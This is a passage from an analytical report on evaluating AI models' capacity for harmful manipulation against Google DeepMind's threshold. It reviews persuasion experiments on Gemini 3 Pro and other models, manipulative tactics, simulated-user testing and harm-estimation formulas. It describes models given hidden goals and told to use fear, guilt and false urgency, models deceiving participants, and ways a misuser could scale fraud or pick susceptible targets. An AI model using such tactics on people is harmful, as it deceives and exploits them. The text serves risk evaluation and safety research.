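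Finance is the strongest candidate for assessment because both the misuser's gain and the victims' possible losses are high. Fewer people have a motive to manipulate others about health, but the worst losses there are permanent. In politics, most changed votes don't change an election's result. El-Sayed and colleagues think political beliefs may be particularly difficult to manipulate, though successful manipulation may be more harmful.

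Companionship and romance differ from the other contexts because the severe harm usually comes from financial or medical decisions, not from the relationship itself. For example, a man who falls in love with a chatbot may lose little until it persuades him to hand over his savings or stop taking his medicine. An evaluator could therefore treat a relationship as a way of influencing these decisions, and compare how people respond to a request from a companion of several weeks with how they respond to the same request from a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model, which is enough for an argument about investment funds but hardly enough for a friendship to form.

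El-Sayed and colleagues cite some evidence that relationships increase a model's influence. One study found that human-like appeals were especially effective at manipulating people who wanted social connection. Another found that lonely people shared slightly more information with companion programs. These results justify testing companionship, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be on a decision as serious as handing over a pension.

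Mental health deserves a separate test because the conversation itself can lead to a death, as the Belgian case suggests. Some misusers may want that outcome, since the FBI has warned about online groups that pressure children into harming themselves. It would also take far fewer victims to pass the low bar here than in most financial fraud.

Mental illness can also make people easier to manipulate in other contexts. El-Sayed and colleagues mention that bipolar disorder can increase risk-taking, which matters when someone is deciding whether to invest. Poverty can have a similar effect, because a large promised reward is more tempting to someone who can't pay the rent. In explaining the ban on manipulative systems, EU lawmakers mention people in extreme poverty and harm that accumulates over time (*AI Act Documents*). Such vulnerabilities and cumulative harm are reasons to test models on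 more than brief chats with the general public.

### When a few persuaded people are enough

A fraudster or a political operative usually has to change many decisions to cause severe harm. Other misusers need to change only one or a few, because the person they persuade can hurt others or controls something valuable.

Violence is the clearest example of a harm that falls mostly on people other than the person manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues include it among outcome harms, and the explanation in *AI Act Documents* covers harm to the manipulated person "or another person". Akbulut and colleagues' focus on the target's own interests fits violence less well.

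One man murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, which passes the low bar. Most terrorist attacks kill far fewer. Passing the high bar of 2,000 people would require something like the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000.

Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A London court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him, and sentenced him to nine years in 2023. No recruiter had directed the chatbot, and Chail was mentally ill and might have gone ahead without it. The case suggests that a chatbot can reinforce a violent plan, but it doesn't show that a misuser could use one to persuade somebody who wasn't already planning violence.

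Violent movements already recruit without AI, so an assessor also has to estimate what a model would add. A human recruiter can hold only a few long conversations at once, and each may expose him to the police. A model removes the limit on how many conversations he can hold. But many recruits join through friends or relatives, and a chatbot may be a poor substitute for them.

King writes that Google's manipulation study does not cover terrorism or child safety, which the company tests separately. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers used about 75,000 prompts on topics such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that overtly harmful replies were rare. The testers counted harmful replies but did not measure whether they persuaded anyone, so the result is more useful for judging safeguards than for applying the threshold.

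Staff who control money can lose a lot of it in one decision. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. Forty losses of that size would total $1 billion. The fake video probably mattered more than any conversational skill, so the case is weaker evidence of how well a language model can persuade people than of how much one employee can lose.

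Criminals already cause severe harm in this way without much help from language models. In 2024, victims reported to the FBI about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud, and much of that fraud involves tricking staff into making payments. A model would have to increase these losses by about 36% to add $1 billion.

Manipulators could also target staff who control computer systems. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool, while other accounts pressed him to accept help. There is no public evidence that AI played a part, but a model might be able to keep up two years of friendliness with far less human effort. An attack like this also falls under Google's cyber threshold, so the evaluators for manipulation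 and cyber might each assume that the other team is covering it.

Officials who control soldiers or police are harder to reach, but misleading one of them could be far more dangerous. After the 2008 Mumbai terrorist attacks, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Diplomats then established that the minister had not made the call.

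Google's threshold concerns what a model is capable of, so "systematically" seems better read as describing the model's ability than how often someone uses it. A model that could reliably persuade whoever was president would have a systematic ability, even if a misuser needed it only once. The word still fits such cases awkwardly, because misleading one president once is hardly systematic, but requiring repeated use would exclude some of the worst outcomes.

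Many organisations require two people to approve an important decision. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of persuading any one clerk, and two clerks judge independently, its chance of persuading both is one in a million. In practice, a clerk who is persuaded may vouch for the request to a colleague. If the colleague then agrees half the time, the chance is 1 in 2,000. An assessor who counts this rule as a defence should therefore find out whether the second person checks independently.

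### Why the average says little

Persuasion experiments usually report results for a whole group, which can hide the few people who matter most here. Suppose a model shifts attitudes to violence by an average of 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. It may have moved everyone by 0.1 points, which would probably have no practical effect. The same average could also come from one person in 1,000 moving from complete rejection of violence to complete acceptance while the rest didn't change, and only this second pattern is likely to produce an attacker.

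With enough targets, even very rare susceptibility becomes dangerous. If a misuser's model talks to $N$ people, and each independently has a probability $p$ of acting, the chance that at least one acts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000 and $N$ at 200,000, that chance is about 86%, although almost everyone ignores the model.

An ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss an effect that turns very few people violent. Of the 10,101 people in Google's studies, about 6,700 talked with the model and the rest read information cards. Even if researchers could ethically and reliably detect who would turn violent, there would be a 93% chance of finding nobody in a group of 6,700. Finding nobody would also be weak reassurance, because it would rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above roughly 1 in 2,200. At that rate, 200,000 conversations would produce about 90 attackers.

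Susceptibility also varies between people, and a misuser would look for the most susceptible. El-Sayed and colleagues list factors that can make someone easier to influence, including adolescence, mental illness, loneliness, poverty, lack of knowledge and the timing of the message. If one person in 1,000 had a 1% chance of acting and everybody else had none, the average would again be 1 in 100,000. A misuser who could pick out the susceptible people would need 200 conversations instead of 200,000 to expect two attackers.

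This reasoning is easy to abuse because nobody knows $p$, so an assessor can reach any conclusion by inventing a small number and multiplying it by a large population. A better starting point is the historical record of how many people heard similar appeals from human recruiters and how many of them acted. Such records are incomplete, but they narrow the range of plausible values for $p$.

The same calculation works for clerks at thousands of companies, because a criminal doesn't care which one pays. It works less well for a head of government, because $N$ is one and the outcome depends on how that person and her advisers respond. An average from paid volunteers is little help in predicting that.

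### The context missing from the list

A misuser can read a published list of tested contexts and pick something else. This is a serious objection to testing only some contexts, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the same model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. A model tested in English on American investors could behave quite differently with Indian patients.

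Suppose an evaluator has tested three contexts and left six untested, and has no idea in which of the nine the model is most persuasive. Each is equally likely to be the one, so the chance that it is among the untested contexts is

$$\frac{6}{9}\approx 67\%.$$

Testing three more contexts would cut the chance to a third. The true figure could be higher, because developers may train models to be especially careful in the contexts they expect evaluators to test. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards may partly explain the weak results in health.

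The context in which a model is most persuasive may offer no way to cause severe harm. A misuser who wants to cause such harm needs to influence decisions that can lead to deaths, large financial losses or the loss of political rights, and he has to reach either many people or the right person. An assessor can therefore start from the harm and ask which decisions could kill 50 people or lose $1 billion, and who makes them. Those people include company staff and potential attackers, neither of whom featured in Google's three domains.

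Assessors will still miss some contexts. They can partly address this by drawing up a longer list, picking one or two entries at random for each new model, and keeping the choice secret until the test. If the model is much better at manipulating people in those contexts than in the regular ones, assessors can't conclude from the regular tests that the risk is low. They should also update the list in response to real incidents. King writes that Google is already exploring how to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. This could make its tests more relevant to radicalisation.

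The objection weakens a negative verdict much more than a positive one. Strong evidence from a single context can show that a model meets the threshold, even if the list omits other contexts. A finding that a model falls short applies only to the contexts assessed. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, and the experiment it published alongside that conclusion measured whether people in Britain changed their opinions, signed petitions or donated to causes. The experiment provides some evidence about political persuasion in Britain, but very little about whether the model could manipulate a payments clerk in Hong Kong.

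## Measuring how far a model can change beliefs and behaviour

Researchers measure how well a model changes minds by letting it talk to volunteers and comparing them with similar people who never talked to it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Between 838 and 1,362 people took part in each experiment, 10,101 in all.

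### What the participants did

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal, such as letting American police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, it was their split between the two funds, and in health, their preference between the two supplements.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. Two groups chatted with the model. It had a hidden goal in both groups, but was told to use manipulative tactics in only one. The third group read six cards of written arguments, without AI. The cards were also one-sided, so all three groups were exposed to persuasion, and the study compares chatting with the model to reading one-sided text.

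Participants gave their opinion again after at least five exchanges with the model or after reading the cards. The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if the participant had started on the opposite side from the one the model or cards argued for and then crossed the midpoint. They counted it as "strengthened" if the participant had started neutral or in agreement and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs hide the size of the change, which makes them awkward for a threshold about changing beliefs "substantially". A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 45 doesn't, even though it is a much larger change.

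Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their chosen portfolio. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and spend part of their bonus on a trial of their chosen supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

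The finance measure is hard to interpret because any bonus a participant invested went into the portfolio they had chosen. Participants who ignored the model could also invest, so the measure may reflect confidence in their own judgement as much as obedience to the model.

### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. If $p_1$ is the share of people who changed after talking with the model and $p_0$ is the share who changed after reading the cards, the odds ratio is

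$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. To turn a ratio back into a percentage, the reader needs the baseline $p_0$:

$$p_1 = \frac{OR \times p_0}{1 - p_0 + OR \times p_0}.$$

An odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% baseline to 66.7%, a 10% baseline to 18.2%, and a 1% baseline to 2.0%. Depending on the baseline, the same ratio can therefore mean about 17 more people in every hundred or only one more.

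The largest odds ratio in the study is 4.76, for strengthened beliefs in finance. The share of people whose beliefs were strengthened rose from 17% to 49%, which is about three times as many. The ratio is larger than three because it compares odds rather than shares.

The distinction matters for misuse because the outcomes a criminal wants are usually rare. Few people who hear a stranger's investment pitch send him their savings, and doubling the odds would still leave few who do. The conversion also assumes that the ratio stays the same when the baseline changes. Google's experiments provide no evidence that a ratio measured on a choice between two invented funds would hold for an offer that almost everybody refuses.

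### Results in finance, policy and health

The table converts the study's counts into percentages. The odds ratios are for the model with instructions to manipulate, relative to the cards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model instructed to manipulate | Odds ratio |
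|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
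| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

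Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance, less well in policy and worst in health. In health, the model given only a hidden goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Health participants also found the model repetitive and rated it less helpful and knowledgeable than finance and policy participants did.

But health came last partly because its cards worked so well. They strengthened 58% of preferences, against 17% for the finance cards. The model instructed to manipulate strengthened more preferences in health (59%) than in finance (49%), and flipped more in health (55%) than in policy (49%). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger baseline could explain part of the gap. They had presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views on the finance cards. The study suggests that invented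 reviews may influence people about health roughly as well as a chatbot does, not that people are hard to influence on the subject.

The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on belief. In finance, where the model did best, the share of people who staked their bonus rose by 10 percentage points, while the share whose beliefs flipped rose by 30. In policy, petition signing rose by about 7 points, and the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, no measure of behaviour changed significantly. Google's threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, but the study provides much weaker evidence for a change in behaviour, which leads more directly to harm.

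The tests that found India different from Britain and the United States pooled the groups before comparing countries, so they don't show that the model caused the differences. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments, but they may be more willing to donate regardless of what they have just read.

### Using tactics and changing minds

These results concern the model's efficacy, or how often people change after talking with it. To measure its propensity as well, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

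- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or disparaging an outside group
- casting doubt on the news or other people
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. These figures are rough because the checking model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of mostly borderline cases.

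The extra tactics made little difference to outcomes in the policy domain. The more manipulative model flipped 49% of opposing beliefs and the other model 46%, and rates of petition signing and donation were almost identical. None of the differences in the four policy outcomes was significant. Across all three domains, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. The researchers didn't count tactics in finance or health, so it is unclear whether tactics produced those three differences.

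Some tactics may backfire. People tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear and guilt, while their beliefs tended to change more in conversations where it attacked outside groups. These are only correlations, however. The model may have turned to fear after milder arguments failed, in which case fear would look ineffective even if it helped.

For misuse, efficacy (how much the model changes beliefs and behaviour) matters more than propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques). If an appeal to guilt doesn't work, a criminal can tell the model to try something else. He can also try hundreds of different instructions, while Google tried two kinds. The efficacy results are therefore better read as a lower limit on what a determined person could achieve with the model in the same tasks.

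The study may not have measured manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy", because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The model that had only a hidden goal was told not to deceive anyone, and more than 90% of its policy replies contained none of the eight tactics. Some participants in finance may have understood the two funds better after asking questions about them.

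This objection has some merit, since Google's threshold refers to "manipulative capabilities". But subtracting the honest part of the effect would be unsafe when estimating misuse. A fraudster could use a model to give accurate information about inflation, interest rates and the low returns on savings accounts, and false information only about whether the fund exists. Participants also seem to have been poor at judging whether the model was trying to help them. In finance, those whose model had been instructed to manipulate them gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision.

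### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind had already decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the manipulation threshold. It relied on a smaller experiment with 610 people in Britain, in which 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. The company measured both propensity and efficacy but based its decision mainly on efficacy because the threshold concerns misuse.

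Google DeepMind compared the results with an alert threshold, set below the Critical Capability Level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. If the evidence can't rule out that a model has already reached the level, the company says so and applies safeguards accordingly. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Both models were more effective than the cards on most measures, and the company reports that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

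Outsiders can't check this because Google DeepMind doesn't say what odds ratio or other result would trigger the alert. The experiment also corresponds only to the policy part of the later study. That study found considerably larger effects on beliefs in its finance part, and readers can't tell whether those effects would have come closer to the alert threshold.

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 421 people talked with each model and that about half of them changed their minds. The standard error of the difference between the models is then

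$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{421}} \approx 3.4\ \text{percentage points},$$

so the difference would have to reach almost 7 points to count as significant. For flipped beliefs, which only about half of the participants could show, it would have to reach nearly 10. Gemini 3 Pro could have been noticeably better at manipulation without the experiment detecting it. And even if the two models were equally good, that wouldn't settle whether either meets the threshold, since the threshold's baseline is a world without generative AI.

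The verdict applies only to Gemini 3 Pro and may not hold for newer models. As of late July 2026, Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety listed no full safety report for any later model. The company does summarise test results in the model card for each release, where anyone assessing a newer Gemini model can check them.

### Comparisons with skilled people

A set of cards is a weak baseline for judging how persuasive a model is. Fraudsters and political campaigns already employ professional persuaders, so it is useful to know whether a model does better than those professionals.

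*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a human or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

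The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance against the AI. They held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

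| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of humans. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

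Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text it writes. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was closely related to how far opinions moved, and predicted this better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing which persuaders made things up. If the number of claims causes the change in opinion, a misuser may lose little persuasive power by letting a model invent its facts.

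This is also a reason to doubt that Google's test measured the most a misuser could achieve. Google instructed its model to use tactics such as fear and guilt, while Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to provide information, because earlier research had found that this worked best on political attitudes. Evaluators should probably test a model that gives people a large number of plausible claims, some of them false, as well as one that frightens them.

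In the fourth experiment, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a professional canvasser and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This is one of the few results in which AI clearly changed behaviour more than trained professionals did, though nobody could lose more than £1.

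The effects faded considerably. Among the people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first. This fading matters a lot for a campaign that starts months before an election, but hardly at all for a fraud that needs only one payment.

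Neither Google's study nor this one separates honest persuasion from deception. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) separates them with quiz questions. Participants answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with a partner that tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a person who earned money when the participant picked the answer they were steered towards.

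People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Claude's lead over humans was therefore about three times as large in deception as in honest persuasion. These percentages overstate the partners' influence, because some people would have picked the same answer alone. However, the participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and victims of real fraud rarely get such a warning.

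Liu and colleagues also found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. They attribute the decline to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. If they are right, a misuser would do better to target decisions where the victim discovers the deception late, such as investing in a fake pension fund, from which the victim may not try to withdraw any money for ten years.

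The comparisons with humans also have limits. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which real scammers do constantly. They were also strangers to the people they talked to and communicated only in writing. A fraudster who has spent weeks befriending his victim over the phone might still do better than a model.

### What simulated users can show

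Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also test models on simulated users. A second language model plays a person who has to make a decision, and evaluators study the conversation. Google DeepMind uses this method to measure a model's propensity to manipulate.

Simulations are good for finding out what a model will write. Evaluators can run thousands of conversations overnight and repeat them for each new version to see whether it uses more false urgency than the last. They can also give the model more aggressive instructions than an ethics committee would allow in a study with real people.

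Models can use manipulative tactics at different rates with simulated users than with real people. In simulated policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found these tactics in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, roughly twice the rate with real participants. When the model had only a hidden goal, the rate was 22.3% in simulation and 8.8% with real participants. They suggest that simulated users converse differently from real ones. In both settings, the rate was higher with instructions to manipulate than with only the hidden goal, so simulations may rank conditions correctly while exaggerating how often the tactics occur.

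Simulations can't show whether a real person would change their mind. In Google DeepMind's study, the simulated users were told how much they knew and how readily to give in. When talking to the model, one type of user had "a tendency to accept its advice". If evaluators counted that user's agreement as successful manipulation, they would mostly be measuring their own instructions. For this reason, Google DeepMind doesn't use its simulations to judge how effective a model's manipulation is.

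Simulated users could become more useful if researchers checked them against real ones. For example, a researcher could simulate all nine of Google's experiments without giving the simulator the results, and see whether it predicted that the cards would work well in health and badly in finance. If it did, it might help predict similar low-stakes choices. It would still be untested on decisions about life savings or cancer treatment, because there are no experimental results to check it against.

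### Why the stakes stay small

Such results don't exist because it would be unethical to try to persuade people to refuse chemotherapy and measure how many die. In Google's study, an ethics committee chaired by outside academics supervised the experiments. Before finishing, participants had to watch a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then pass a quiz on it. The largest bonus in the American experiments was about $3, whereas a person manipulated out of a $50,000 pension could lose roughly 17,000 times as much.

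The debriefing protects participants, but it also stops researchers from learning how long a harmful belief would have lasted. Once participants know that the fund was invented, asking them about it a month later is pointless.

It is unclear whether low-stakes experiments overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. People probably think harder before risking a pension than before risking $1, and they can ask a spouse or search the internet, whereas participants in Google's study couldn't leave their browser window. But a real misuser can choose vulnerable targets, pretend to be a bank, keep talking for months and offer much larger rewards than any experimenter would. Nobody has measured the sizes of these opposing effects.

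Researchers could narrow the gap somewhat by varying the amount at risk from $1 to $100, refunding all losses afterwards, and checking whether the model's effect shrinks as the amount grows. If the effect fell by half over that range, it would be hard to argue that it is as large at $50,000 as at $1.

Researchers could also study serious decisions in which the model argues for the choice that benefits the person, such as joining a pension scheme or taking prescribed heart tablets. These studies would be ethical at much higher stakes, but they would probably overestimate how well a model can persuade people to make harmful choices. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude far more often when it argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, partly because many already knew the right answer. Similarly, a patient who already suspects that she needs her heart tablets would be easier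 to persuade to take them.

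## Turning a measured effect into expected harm

A persuasion experiment measures how much more often people change their minds or act after talking with a model. To turn that result into expected harm, an evaluator also needs to know how many people a misuser could reach, what each victim would lose, and how much harm the misuser could have done without the model. Few of these numbers come from experiments, and some are little better than guesses.

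Diffuse and concentrated harm need separate calculations. An evaluator can estimate the losses from thousands of frauds by multiplying averages, but a single disaster has no useful average, so the estimate of expected harm depends on how much more likely the model makes it.

### Diffuse harm

For harm spread over many people, the additional expected harm in a year, $H$, is

$$H = C \times N \times e \times (p_1 - p_0) \times r \times L \times s.$$

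| Factor | Meaning | Where a value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Campaigns in a year | Police and security companies' reports on how many gangs exist and how often each one strikes |
| $N$ | People contacted in each campaign | Contact lists that police have seized |
| $e$ | Share of those people who engage | Response rates in past frauds, marketing or canvassing |
| $p_1 - p_0$ | Added probability that someone who engages does the harmful act | Experiments like Google's, adjusted for higher stakes |
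| $r$ | Share of the effect that lasts until the person acts | Follow-up surveys |
| $L$ | Average loss per act | Victims' reports, court records, medical studies |
| $s$ | Share of the harm that safeguards don't stop | Testers' attempts to get round the safeguards |

Persuasion experiments can't measure the engagement rate $e$, because researchers pay the participants to hold the conversation. People who answer a stranger's message may also be more trusting than paid volunteers, so experiments may understate the added probability for likely victims.

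The lasting share $r$ matters only if time passes between the conversation and the act. If a fraud victim pays on the spot, $r$ is 1. For a vote several months away, $r$ could be small, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on policy opinions had largely faded months later.

The loss $L$ has to be the mean loss per victim. If nine victims lose $1,000 each and a tenth loses $491,000, the median loss is $1,000 but the mean is $50,000, and only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of victims.

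Google's threshold doesn't take safeguards into account, so $s$ is 1 when an evaluator decides whether a model has reached it. A lower value is appropriate for residual risk. The formula applies $s$ only to the additional harm because a gang that can't use the model will presumably go back to its old methods. Defences that exist anyway, such as a bank's checks on large transfers, belong in the estimates of $p_1$, $p_0$ and $L$, and counting them again in $s$ would understate the harm.

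### An invented campaign

Suppose a gang contacts 1,000,000 people about a fake pension fund, and 2% of them, or 20,000, engage. When the gang's human callers talk to these people, 1% hand over their savings. When a model does the talking, 3% do. Victims pay at once, and the gang runs a stolen copy of the model without safeguards, so $r$ and $s$ are both 1. The number of extra victims is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 400.$$

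A model that adds only one victim per 2,500 people contacted adds 400 victims to a campaign that reaches one million people. If each loses $50,000, the model adds $20 million in losses per campaign. Fifty such campaigns in a year add $1 billion, which reaches the low severity bar.

The rise from 1% to 3% is invented, but Google's finance experiments give some idea of what a measured effect would imply. Akbulut and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.52 for participants staking their bonus after talking with the model instructed to manipulate. Applied to a 1% baseline, that ratio would raise the rate to 1.5%, adding about 100 victims and $5 million per campaign, so it would take about 200 campaigns to add $1 billion. The odds ratio for flipped beliefs was 3.44, which would raise the rate to 3.4%, adding about 470 victims and $24 million per campaign.

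The same experiments therefore support estimates that differ almost fivefold, depending on whether the evaluator uses behaviour or belief. Behaviour seems the better choice, since people lose money by acting, but it is unclear whether either ratio holds at a 1% baseline. Sampling error is minor compared with this problem. The 95% interval for the behaviour ratio corresponds to an increase of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, so repeating the same experiment with more people would not improve the harm estimate much.

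The finance experiments also used only text, so they don't show whether a gang that phones its victims with a synthetic voice would do better or worse.

### When AI makes campaigns cheaper

So far, the gangs run 50 campaigns a year with or without the model. If the model makes campaigns cheaper, gangs may run more of them. With $C_0$ campaigns before and $C_1$ after, and $r$ and $s$ still at 1, the additional harm is

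$$H = N \times e \times L \times (C_1 p_1 - C_0 p_0).$$

Suppose the model raises the number of campaigns from 50 to 150 and the number of victims per campaign from 200 to 600. The total number of victims then rises from 10,000 to 90,000, and losses rise by $4 billion. Better persuasion in the original 50 campaigns accounts for $1 billion of the increase, and the 100 new campaigns account for the other $3 billion.

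Even a model that persuades no better than the human callers would add $1 billion in harm, because the 100 new campaigns would have 200 victims each. An experiment comparing this model with skilled people would find no difference in persuasiveness, so an evaluator has to estimate more than efficacy.

Whether cheap conversation leads to more campaigns depends on what limits gangs now. Suppose callers earn $6 an hour. If each of the 20,000 people who engage needs an hour of talk, the callers cost $120,000, a tiny part of the $10 million that a campaign with human callers brings in. Such a gang is probably short of something else, such as bank accounts that can receive the money, so a model that costs almost nothing to run would hardly help. But if it takes 100 hours to win each person's trust, the callers cost $12 million and the campaign loses money. A model that could do the same work for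 20 cents an hour would cost $400,000 and make the campaign very profitable.

Real gangs drop unpromising targets early, so the difference would be smaller. But AI probably still adds the most campaigns in frauds that depend on long relationships.

I have found no good measurements of how many more manipulation campaigns AI would produce.

The closest evidence comes from cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how AI changes the expected losses in nine attack scenarios. The estimated number of attacks generally rose, most of all for phishing (deceptive emails) and data breaches by less capable attackers. But the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason losses changed, partly because more attempts raise the risk of detection. Most of these estimates came from a language model playing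 the part of security experts, so they are weak evidence even for cyber attacks.

Harm also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of campaigns. Together, 150 campaigns would make 150 million contacts, many of them with the same people. Newspapers would warn readers about the fake fund, and a gang can't steal savings that another gang has already taken. An evaluator who triples the number of campaigns in an estimate should therefore lower the engagement rate or the average loss.

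### Concentrated harm

For a single large event, the additional expected harm is

$$H = (q_1 - q_0) \times S,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the probabilities of the event in a given year with and without the model, and $S$ is its size.

Suppose misusers try to persuade operators at chemical plants to disable a safety system, and a successful sabotage would kill 500 people. They make 20 attempts a year. Each has a 10% chance of drawing an operator into a long conversation, and an operator who agrees to the sabotage succeeds 25% of the time. Without the model, misusers persuade 0.2% of the operators they talk to, and with it they persuade 1%. The probability of a disaster is then about

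$$20 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.5\%$$

with the model and 0.1% without it. The model adds 0.4 percentage points, or two expected deaths a year.

Two expected deaths are far below the low bar of 50. But the disaster would kill 500 people, ten times that bar, and the model makes it five times as likely. An evaluator should therefore report the disaster's probability and death toll as well as their product, so that readers can apply either reading of Google's threshold.

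*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm in much the same way. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage. It splits the probability into steps and estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Estimating the steps this way matters when success at one makes the next easier, for example if an operator who has been persuaded vouches for the misuser to a colleague.

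History is only a loose check on such numbers. If no comparable sabotage has happened in 50 years, the annual probability is probably below 6%, but 50 years is too short a period to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%.

### Choosing the baseline

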